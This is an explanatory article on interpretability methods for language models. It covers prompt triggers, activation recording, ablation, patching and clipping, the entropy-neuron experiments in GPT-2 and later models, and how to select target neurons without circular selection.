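# Using prompts to activate specific neurons in a language model: design, measurement and controls

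## What a prompt trigger is and what it can show

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it uses many thousands of small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number that depends on the text. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these neurons respond to and how they affect the model's predictions. One way to do this is to choose some neurons (the target set) and vary one part or property of the prompt (the trigger) to make them more active. Researchers compare the neurons' activity on this prompt with their activity on a control prompt that differs only in the trigger.

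*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) compared the prompts "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" in a study of gender bias that centred on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "nurse", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. After "man", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. The outputs alone show that changing one word reversed the prediction, but not whether some chosen neurons took part in the reversal or which property of the word "man" activated them.

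### From text to activations

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The nurse said that" makes four of them in GPT-2. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the starting value of the token's hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state twice, first the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the outputs of all earlier components, as *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

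Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Another matrix maps this average back into the hidden state. Swapping "nurse" for "man" therefore doesn't change the hidden state at "The", but it can change the hidden states at every later position, including "that", where the model predicts the pronoun.

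The MLP works on one position at a time, and the neurons are its hidden units. In GPT-2 and other older models, a neuron computes

a = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the hidden state at that position after a normalising step, w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is a nonlinear function. The product w · x is large when the hidden state points in the same direction as the input weights. The usual choice for σ is GELU, which passes large positive sums through almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. The result a is the activation: one number, for one neuron, at one token position of one prompt. Stolfo and colleagues label neurons by layer and index, so that 6.412 is neuron 412 of layer 6. There are a lot of them. GPT-2 Small has a hidden state of 768 numbers and four times as many neurons in each of its 12 layers, which comes to 36,864.

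Most newer models use gated neurons, a form that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed. Without the biases, which many models omit, the formula is

a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x)

where g is a second list of input weights, the gate, and Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with this design. The activation is the whole product, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines it, so recording only one of the two factors gives a different quantity. Labels are a trap here. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the name "gate" to the weights inside Swish, while Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, give it to the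 weights outside.

The gate also changes what "more active" means. A plain GELU neuron is either clearly positive or close to zero. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a gated neuron can also be strongly negative, depending on the sign of w · x. A trigger that takes a gated neuron from 0 to −3 produces a strong response but lowers the activation, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which direction counts as more active.

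Each neuron also has a list of output weights, one for each entry in the hidden state. The model multiplies these weights by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the hidden state. The layer's output is the sum of these results over all neurons, plus any bias. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading the input weights as keys that match a pattern in the text and the output weights as values that represent the tokens likely to follow. This is a helpful first picture, but a neuron's output need not match what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models and found many neurons, mostly in early and middle layers, that add more of the direction they detect. Neurons in later layers tend to subtract it. A neuron that is highly active on "man" might therefore make "he" more likely, make it less likely, or promote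 something unrelated to pronouns. Some neurons, called entropy neurons, mainly change how confident the prediction is.

### Tools that act inside the model

Prompt experiments rarely stand alone, and four other terms come up constantly beside them.

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value to see what changes. Zero is the simplest choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) consider the neuron's average over a dataset slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a neuron. Using the average is called mean ablation, and it adds (average activation − actual activation) × output weights to the hidden state, according to the formula of Stolfo and colleagues.

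Steering sets or adds to activations directly while the prompt stays the same. Many researchers add a whole vector to the hidden state. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a common way to compute this vector, which is to take the average activations on one group of prompts and subtract the average on a contrasting group.

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It takes two prompts and three passes through the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. With the pair above, the experimenter runs both prompts normally, then reruns "The nurse said that" with chosen neurons held at the values they had for "man", and checks whether "he" becomes more likely.

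A sparse-autoencoder feature is a unit in a second network, which researchers train to represent the model's activations with a few active components. They do this because of a long-standing doubt about whether single neurons are the meaningful units. On one influential view, which Gerstner and Schütze review, the meaningful units are directions that combine several neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) disputes that features are much easier to interpret than single neurons.

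A result about one kind of unit should not be assumed to hold for another without a test, and the same word can refer to different kinds. For instance, Vig and colleagues use "neurons" to mean entries of the hidden state, not MLP units.

### Changing the prompt or setting the neurons

When the experimenter changes only the text, the model itself computes every activation that follows, so every neuron value and every combination of values is one that the model can produce from a prompt. Ordinary prose may still never produce that combination, since a prompt can also be gibberish. The drawback is that changing the text affects far more than the target neurons. Replacing "nurse" with "man" alters attention heads, hidden states and neurons in every layer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering in which every token position gets its own intervention.

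Setting neurons directly, unlike prompting, alters only the chosen neurons, so every later change in the model follows from them. But it may put the model in a state that it never enters by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small geometric example that this can happen even when each neuron's value is one it takes in ordinary runs. In the example, the joint activations of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius r. One prompt puts them at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. The proof extends to nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the neurons' axes. Patching a few "man" values into a "nurse" run is the same kind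 of operation.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a stronger result for steering in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered hidden state exactly. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the hidden states they can produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift by a steering vector has probability zero of landing on one of them. Even if a vector is built to hit such a point, the steered and prompted runs almost surely diverge at the next token. The theorem concerns exact equality of the whole hidden state, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. It does not exclude a prompt that brings one neuron, or ten, very close to a chosen value.

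It is less clear how much harm unnatural states do. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which have no effect on later layers, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for the pernicious kind in four models, partly with prompts close to the nurse example ("The king from Paris said that", followed by "he" or "she"). In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes from one type of intervention on a grammar task did so. This type was unusually aggressive because an optimiser chose what to change, and Liu and Chen had barred it from the part of the hidden state most likely to carry the real signal. Their test is also unreliable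 when each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is odd.

Some interventions seem to keep hidden states close to their natural range. In experiments on Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and added noise kept the length of the hidden state between 0.91 and 1.10 times its original value, compared with a natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The evidence on direction is a little weaker, because the reported similarity to the original state was above 0.99, while 95% of natural pairs exceeded 0.997.

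A prompt pair can also help set a realistic size for a steering intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measures how far activations move between a shuffled and a correct prompt, then tests whether steering still works when it moves them by the same amount. Similarly, if "man" raises a neuron's activation by 0.4, an effect that appears only when the experimenter raises it by 6 is weak evidence about what "man" does.

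### The causal picture and its three claims

Vig and colleagues take their causal model from medicine. A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health. Only part of the drug's total effect therefore runs through the aspirin. In a prompt experiment, the trigger corresponds to the drug, the target set to the aspirin, and the output to the patient's health. The trigger affects the output partly through the target set and partly through all the remaining heads and neurons. Unlike a doctor, who can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug, the experimenter can run both versions of the same sentence through the model.

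Suppose, as an invented case, that an experimenter has fixed a target set of ten neurons, believes that they respond to nouns for men, and uses "man" in place of "nurse" as the trigger. To explain the switch from "she" to "he" by these neurons, the experimenter has to defend three claims:

- Activation: the ten neurons are more active on "The man said that" than on "The nurse said that".
- Property: they are more active because "man" denotes a male person, and not because of some other difference between the two words.
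- Mediation: their change in activation carries at least part of the switch from "she" to "he".

Only a recording of the ten neurons can support the claim that the prompt activates them. The switch in pronouns is not enough, because other units could produce it while the ten neurons' activations stay the same.

Even if the recording shows a rise, the claim about which property the neurons respond to can still be false. "Man" is shorter and more common than "nurse", and it does not name an occupation. The ten neurons might respond to any word for a person that doesn't specify an occupation. "The woman said that" would then raise their activations just as much, and the label "male noun neurons" would be wrong. More prompts are needed to separate the candidate properties.

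Yona and colleagues studied a few neurons in Llama 2 that become highly active when a prompt repeats one word many times. These neurons also respond to the first token of any sequence, repeated or not, so an experimenter who had tested only repetition might well have mislabeled them repetition neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the unusually large hidden states in both cases. Yona and colleagues trace the overlap to the first attention layer, which cannot distinguish a long run of identical tokens from a single token at the start.

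Even if further prompts confirm the property claim, and the ten neurons respond to "man", "king" and "uncle" but not to "woman", "queen" or "aunt", the mediation claim can still be false. The neurons' output weights may point in directions that don't affect pronouns, or other neurons may produce the whole effect on the pronoun. Patching the ten "man" values into the "nurse" run would then leave "he" about as unlikely as before. Recording activations on more prompts cannot reveal this, because the mediation claim is about what happens after the neurons activate.

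The claims also depend on each other less than their order suggests. Mediation requires activation, since neurons whose activation the trigger does not change cannot carry its effect, but it does not require the property claim. Neurons that respond to a missing occupation could still carry the switch to "he". Patching does not by itself show which property the neurons respond to. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it traces whatever differs between the two prompts, and "nurse" and "man" differ in both gender and occupation.

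If ablating the ten neurons barely changes the pronoun, they may still have produced the effect before ablation, because other components can compensate for their loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the ones that normally do a task, and they cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

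## One complete experiment: repeated text and entropy neurons

In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues duplicated passages of web text and recorded how six neurons in GPT-2 Small responded to the second copy. The model was already old and has only 124 million parameters, but the experiment is worth following in full because it runs from choosing the neurons to intervening on them, and because other groups have since tested parts of it on larger models.

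Researchers call these six units entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and p is the probability of each token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely, so low entropy is a rough sign of confidence. Two other groups had already noticed the neurons in GPT-2. One speculated that they add a constant bias to the hidden state. The other found that raising their activations changed the entropy more than raising the activations of other neurons, and named them entropy neurons. It was still unclear how the neurons changed the entropy and what they did on ordinary text.

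### Choosing the neurons from their weights

Stolfo and colleagues searched the 3,072 neurons of the last layer for an unusual combination of two properties. One is a high weight norm. A neuron's weight norm is the square root of the sum of its squared output weights, and it determines how far one unit of activation moves the hidden state. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron whose weights stay large probably does something useful.

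The other property is a small, even effect on the token scores, or logits. The matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores has one row of weights, u, for each token. With w_out for the neuron's output weights, the measure is

LogitVar = variance over all tokens of (u · w_out) / (‖u‖ ‖w_out‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the token's row and the neuron's output. It is positive for tokens whose scores the neuron raises and negative for those it lowers. If the cosine is nearly the same for all 50,257 tokens, the variance is low and the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every score. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

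Six neurons had both large output weights and an unusually low LogitVar. The search used no prompts, so repeated text could not have influenced which neurons the group picked. If the group had picked the neurons that respond most to repeated text, a later finding that they respond to it would have meant very little.

### How the neurons change confidence

Before GPT-2 computes the scores, it normalises the hidden state by subtracting the mean of the 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds a long vector to the hidden state. The score matrix is nearly insensitive to this vector's direction, so the vector barely changes the scores directly. But it increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the hidden state. The differences between scores all shrink by about the same factor, and the ranking of the tokens stays nearly the same.

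Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The same token is still the most likely, but the entropy has risen from 0.44 to 0.83.

The explanation requires directions that the score matrix nearly erases. Stolfo and colleagues found them with a singular value decomposition, which sorts the 768 directions of the hidden state by how strongly the matrix passes them on. The strength drops almost to zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions that they call an effective null space. All six neurons write almost exclusively to it.

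They then tested the mechanism with mean ablation on 25,600 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. For each neuron, they measured the average absolute change in the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. They measured it once with the standard deviation free to change and once with it held at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons. For the entropy neurons, holding the standard deviation fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The random neurons are a good control for this test, since each neuron is compared with itself, but they would be a poor control for the size of the effect because the group had selected the six entropy neurons for their large weights.

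About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with about 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism more drastically by removing the normalisation. They replaced the varying standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and retrained GPT-2 Medium a little after each replacement. Ablating the top three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the modified one. In a copy that kept its normalisation but was retrained by the same amount, the effect was weaker than in the original but still present, so retraining explains some of the difference. The model without normalisation was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86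 in the original, but Baroni and colleagues think this increase in confidence is too large to be caused by the disabled neurons alone.

### The duplicated text

If "Mr. Smith" appears early in a prompt and "Mr." comes up again, "Smith" is a good guess for the next token. In this kind of prediction, called induction, a model detects a repeated sequence and continues it. Certain attention heads, called induction heads, are responsible for much of this behaviour. When a token A that was followed by B occurs again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely to be predicted next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines the heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Random tokens avoid confounds from the normal statistics of text, according to *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024).

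Stolfo and colleagues instead used ordinary text as their trigger. They made each 200-token prompt by taking 100 tokens from C4 and appending an identical copy. They used 100 such prompts according to the main text, but 500 according to an appendix. Each token in the second copy also appears 100 positions earlier, so the first copy can serve as the control. This avoids the problem with "nurse" and "man", which differ in several ways at once.

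Both loss and entropy fell markedly on the second copy, so the model had detected the repetition. Four of the six neurons (11.584, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910) changed substantially in average activation. GPT-2's layers are numbered from zero, so layer 11 is the twelfth and last. The entropy neurons' changes were among the largest in the last layer, both in GPT-2 and in LLaMA2 7B.

A fifth neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of the second copy, and its activation then declines. Averaging over all 100 tokens can hide this response, which is a good reason to plot activations by position. At the start of a repetition, the model has little evidence that the text will keep repeating, because the second "Mr." might introduce somebody else. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the neuron adds uncertainty at this point.

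Duplicated text also made four of the token frequency neurons tested in Pythia 410M substantially more active. Token frequency neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Clipping three of the four, by the method described next, raised the entropy compared with a baseline of ten random neurons.

### Clipping the activations

Neuron 11.2378 became more active just as the entropy fell. By the mechanism above, the neuron should make the model less confident, but someone who had only these recordings might conclude that it makes the model more confident.

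To find out, Stolfo and colleagues clipped the activations. They computed a neuron's mean activation on the first copy and then, throughout the second copy, cut any higher value down to that mean:

new activation = min(activation, mean on the first copy)

Mean ablation would also have raised the values below the mean. Clipping leaves them alone and removes only the excess over the first-copy average.

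With 11.2378 clipped, the entropy on the second copy was up to 70% lower. The neuron had been raising the entropy while other parts of the model lowered it, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging. In a separate test on C4 text, they found that the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but limits it when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron became active at "Mes" and reduced the loss.

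The direction of the effect on entropy varied among the other neurons. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly increased the entropy, so these two had been making the model a little more confident. This can happen because adding a vector to the hidden state shortens it if the state already points the opposite way. The experimenter therefore can't tell from the name "entropy neuron" whether a rise in activation will raise or lower the entropy.

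Clipping also has an advantage over raising activations, because it returns a neuron to a level it had just earlier in the same text. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) shows how raising activations can mislead, using a different set of neurons that make a model more likely to repeat itself. Adding 1.0 to their activations in texts without repetition made many of the continuations repetitive. Adding 1.0 to randomly selected neurons also caused repetition, though less often, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the hidden state.

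### Disabling the induction heads

Stolfo and colleagues next asked what makes the entropy neurons respond. Induction heads were the obvious candidates, and a prefix matching score identifies them. The experimenter gives the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measures how much a head attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The average is the head's score, and a perfect induction head scores 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that only about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with the best at 0.98.

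In GPT-2 Small, the three highest-scoring heads were L5H1 (head 1 of layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9. To disable a head, Stolfo and colleagues forced all of its attention onto the first token of the prompt. Many heads attend there when the pattern they respond to is absent, so this imitates an inactive head and is less artificial than setting the head's output to zero.

Disabling any head might disturb a neuron in a later layer, so the group repeated the procedure with six randomly chosen control heads from layers 5 and 6. Like the induction heads, the control heads gave more than 60% of their attention to the first token on average, but their prefix matching scores were below 0.1. This comparison rules out the explanations that heads at this depth always affect the neurons or that any mostly idle head does. The group disabled heads from both sets one at a time and in combinations of up to three.

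Disabling L5H1 alone reduced the mean activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Disabling L5H5 and L6H9 on their own made little difference, but disabling them together with L5H1 brought the neuron close to its level on the first copy. Disabling the control heads had little effect. The induction heads had a significant effect on five of the six entropy neurons. For neuron 11.2870, L5H1 raised the activation on the first few repeated tokens and lowered it afterwards, which fits the neuron's brief response.

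Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether the neuron's input from a head depends on repetition in general or on the particular words repeated. Instead of disabling the head, they replaced its output with its average over the second copy, which keeps whatever the head adds at every repeated token and discards what is specific to each one. With L5H1 replaced this way, the activation of neuron 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8. Most of what the neuron receives from this head therefore seems to be a general signal that text is repeating. Inserting the same average in the first copy had little effect, so the signal probably needs other components as well.

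### Judging the three claims

The recordings are enough to support the claim about activation, because they measure the neurons directly and the researchers chose these neurons before looking at duplicated text.

The property claim is that the neurons respond to repetition. The design doesn't isolate repetition, because the second copy also comes 100 positions later in the prompt. Language models usually predict better with more context, even when nothing repeats, and a neuron might respond to position or to the amount of preceding text. It might also respond to the abrupt break where the end of the first copy meets the start of the second.

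To build a control, the experimenter keeps the last 100 tokens and replaces the first 100 with an unrelated passage. The last 100 tokens are then the same words at the same positions, after a similar break, but they no longer repeat anything. Subtracting a neuron's activations on this prompt from those on the duplicated prompt at each of these positions gives the effect of having seen the passage before.

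Stolfo and colleagues built such prompts in an appendix, but used them only for attribution. They calculated how much each earlier head and MLP layer adds to a neuron's input, then compared the duplicated and control prompts. Induction heads made a strong direct contribution only to neuron 11.2870. For the other five neurons, a head in layer 11 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 contributed more. The direct contribution of the induction heads was often negative, even though disabling them lowered the neurons' activations, so components between the heads and the neurons must reverse the effect. When they measured activation, entropy and loss, they compared the second copy with the first, so position still varies in those measurements.

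The head experiment provides much of the missing evidence. Disabling the three induction heads leaves every token in the same position, but the activation of neuron 11.2378 falls nearly to its first-copy level. If position alone had raised the activation, it should have stayed high. The comparison with matched control heads makes it unlikely that the drop is a side effect of disabling heads in general.

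Stolfo and colleagues also tested naturally occurring repetition, using 1,000 sequences from C4 that contain a repeated run of six tokens, with no token occurring twice within the run. The neurons responded as before, but less strongly. Clipping neuron 11.2378 to its average activation on random text lowered the entropy by up to 20%, compared with 70% on the duplicated passages. Some of the neurons with the largest changes were also different, because a run of six tokens favours neurons such as 11.2870 that respond at the start of a repetition. The trigger's length therefore affects both the size of the result and which neurons appear to matter.

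The clipping experiment tests mediation and shows that the extra activation of neuron 11.2378 changes the output. But the neuron raises entropy while the trigger as a whole lowers it, which makes the 70% figure easy to misread. Suppose that the entropy at some position is 3 on the first copy and 1 on the second, and that clipping the neuron lowers the second value to 0.3. The trigger's total effect is then −2, with the path through the neuron contributing +0.7 and everything else contributing −2.7. The neuron therefore offsets about a quarter of the effect of the rest of the model, rather than carrying 70% of the trigger's effect. The 70% figure is also the largest reduction from clipping this one neuron, not the average. The effects of clipping single neurons do not simply add up to the effect of clipping all six, because all six act through the same division.

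### Conflicts with stored knowledge and answers from documents

If entropy neurons counteract induction, removing them might make a model copy more from its prompt. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can follow the prompt ("Italy"), use its stored knowledge ("France") or give some other answer. They mean-ablated small sets of entropy neurons in five models and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of the same size.

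Ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating at least 91% of the random sets did, but it changed only 0.1% to 1.0% of answers, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons suppress copying from the context. Their breakdown of the answers only partly supports this. The table shows how many answers of each kind switched to the prompt's version after ablation, with the average for random sets in brackets.

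| Model | Other answer → prompt's answer | Stored knowledge → prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

In four of the five models, ablation mostly changed answers that had matched neither the prompt nor stored knowledge. It switched more answers from stored knowledge to the prompt than random ablation did in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B. This mechanism should change few answers, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, and a neuron that only rescales the scores leaves that token in or very near first place. The switches probably come from the small part of the neurons' output that reaches the scores directly.

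The result also depends heavily on the value that replaces the activation. In Llama-3-8B, replacing activations with the mean changed 0.5% of answers and using the median changed 0.1%, but using a value near the top of each neuron's range changed 99.5%. In GPT-2, using the mean changed 0.3% of answers, while using each neuron's most common value changed 93.8%. When nearly every answer changes, the intervention has more likely damaged the model's output than revealed a role in copying.

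The link between induction heads and entropy neurons has held up better. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *INTRYGUE*, using models that answer questions from a supplied document, which is closer to real use than repeating a passage. They ablated the five strongest induction heads on examples where those heads were especially active. Judging by the median, the activations of the entropy neurons fell in all three models tested, while ablating five random heads left them almost unchanged. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

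Kuleshova and colleagues also found that ablating the induction heads raised the entropy of correct answers overall. Stolfo and colleagues saw the same opposition in GPT-2 Small, where the heads make the model more confident and the neurons they activate offset some of that increase. The random heads were a looser control than before because they weren't matched to the induction heads by layer or by how often they are idle.

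These later studies defined entropy neurons differently. Tighidet and colleagues dropped the requirement of a high weight norm, because the neurons that otherwise qualified in Llama-3-8B had lower norms than the rest of the layer. They used LogitVar together with the share of a neuron's output that falls in the null space. Kuleshova and colleagues used LogitVar alone. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) still required a high norm, selecting the top quarter of neurons by norm and then the ten of those with the lowest LogitVar. It compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. The two kinds differ in confidence, but they shared most of their entropy neurons, and the shared neurons had very similar weight statistics. The study concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

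## Choosing the neurons before testing the trigger

An experimenter has to choose the target neurons before testing the trigger, because a result that the selection rule guarantees is not evidence about the trigger. The experimenter can find these neurons by searching the model's weights or by comparing activations on two groups of prompts. They can also multiply the difference in activation by a gradient to estimate how strongly each neuron affects a chosen output.

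### Selection from the weights

The search for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small used only the weights, so the choice of prompts could not bias it. It also took little compute, since it didn't require running the model.

This works best when a neuron's function follows almost directly from its weights. Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so a short calculation gives their effect on the token scores. The same calculation is much less informative for a neuron in layer 3, because eight more layers will change the hidden state it writes to. It is also hard to tell from the weights which texts make a neuron active, so someone looking for neurons that respond to nouns for men would struggle to find them this way.

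### Selection by contrast

Selection by contrast starts from prompts instead. The experimenter collects one group of prompts that have the property of interest and another group that lack it, records every neuron on all of them, and calculates for each neuron

δ = mean activation on prompts with the property − mean activation on prompts without it

If a neuron's average activation is 1.9 on sentences about "man", "king" and "uncle" and 0.4 on matching sentences about "woman", "queen" and "aunt", the difference, δ, is 1.5. Choosing neurons by δ requires only ordinary runs of the model and directly targets neurons that respond to the property. But it also picks up neurons that respond to any other difference between the two groups of sentences, and it doesn't show whether a neuron affects the output.

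In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) describe a simple version developed at the AI company Nous Research. They record each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, calculate δ for every neuron in every layer, and keep the 0.1% with the largest absolute δ. They also exclude neurons that are active on almost every prompt. To find these, they run varied prompts and flag any neuron that is among the top 0.1% of activations on at least 80% of them.

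Selecting neurons by absolute difference includes those whose activation falls as well as those whose activation rises. In a trigger experiment, these changes can cancel out, so the average change across the target set can be near zero even though every neuron in it responds strongly. An experimenter who wants to make neurons more active should rank them by signed δ.

The raw difference also favours neurons with a wide range. Suppose that one neuron averages 20 on the first group and 18 on the second, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and that another averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first neuron has the larger δ (2 against 0.4), although its activations on the two groups overlap almost completely. The second separates the groups very well. Dividing δ by its standard error corrects for this and gives the statistic of Welch's t-test:

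t = δ / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within the groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. With 50 prompts in each group, t is 1 for the first neuron and 20 for the second.

### How many neurons to keep

Selecting the top 0.1% of neurons gives the same number for any two groups of prompts, even if no neuron responds to the property. That number is 37 in GPT-2 Small and about 459 in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. With a significance threshold on t, the number selected depends on the evidence and can be zero. But with thousands of prompts, even tiny differences pass the threshold, so it usually needs to be combined with a minimum difference.

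Herring and colleagues chose 0.1% because it reliably produced the effects they wanted in every size of model they tested. This is a reasonable way to tune a practical tool, but in an experiment, trying several percentages and reporting only the one with the best result selects the neurons based on the result. It is safer to fix the percentage in advance, or to list several in advance and report the results for all of them.

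### Weighting the difference by a gradient

To find neurons that both respond to the trigger and affect the output, the experimenter first chooses a number m that summarises the output, such as the score of "he" minus the score of "she". The formula is

estimated effect = (activation on the triggered prompt − activation on the control prompt) × ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when the neuron's activation a changes slightly. The product estimates how much m would change if the experimenter copied this one activation from the triggered run into the control run. It is therefore a shortcut for activation patching. Three invented neurons show how the ranking differs from one based on either factor alone:

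| Neuron | Change in activation | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Contrast alone would select A, which barely affects the output. The gradient alone would select C, which could strongly affect the output but doesn't respond to the trigger. The product of contrast and gradient selects B.

Patching every neuron in GPT-2 Small separately would take 36,864 extra runs for each pair of prompts. The estimate takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, apply the same formula to the connections between attention heads and MLPs, but warn that it is often inaccurate. The formula treats the effect as proportional to the change in activation,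 but real effects can level off or reverse. To reduce the error, they compute the gradient at several points between the two inputs, a method called integrated gradients.

Older evidence suggests that using information about the output to select neurons helps to avoid general-purpose ones. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) looked for neurons that hold particular facts, and compared a gradient-based score with activation alone. Both methods selected about four neurons per fact. With activation alone, two facts about different relations shared 1.92 neurons on average, so nearly half of each set was not specific to the relation. With the gradient-based score, they shared only 0.09. Selection by contrast would have removed some of the shared neurons by subtracting a control, so the comparison is a little unfair to that method.

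The choice of unit also matters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied integrated gradients to different parts of the MLP, on tasks including subject-verb agreement. It took far fewer neurons than entries of the MLP's output to account for the model's behaviour. The neurons did about as well as sparse-autoencoder features.

Gradient-weighted selection finds neurons for one particular m. A search based on "he" and "she" may miss a neuron that responds just as strongly to the trigger but affects the verb instead. Later tests of mediation also need care, because neurons chosen for their estimated effect on m will tend to affect m on the same prompts.

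### Circular selection and held-out prompts

Suppose an experimenter tests all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small for a difference between prompts that have some property and prompts that don't, using a 1% significance level. Even if no neuron responds to the property, about 369 will pass by chance on average. If the experimenter then runs the same prompts again, the selected neurons are certain to distinguish the two groups, because the model computes the same activations from the same text. This mistake is circular selection, which means testing neurons on the same prompts used to choose them.

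Chance alone can produce large differences between the groups. If every neuron had the same true average on both groups and normally distributed activations with a standard deviation of 1, then with eight prompts per group, the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute δ would differ by about 1.6 standard deviations or more. With 100 prompts per group, the cut-off would fall to about 0.5. Herring and colleagues used groups of 100 for their main benchmark and groups of eight for the other tasks.

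Circular selection also exaggerates real responses. With eight prompts per group, a neuron whose true difference is 0.5 passes a cut-off of 1.6 only when chance makes the difference look more than three times its true size.

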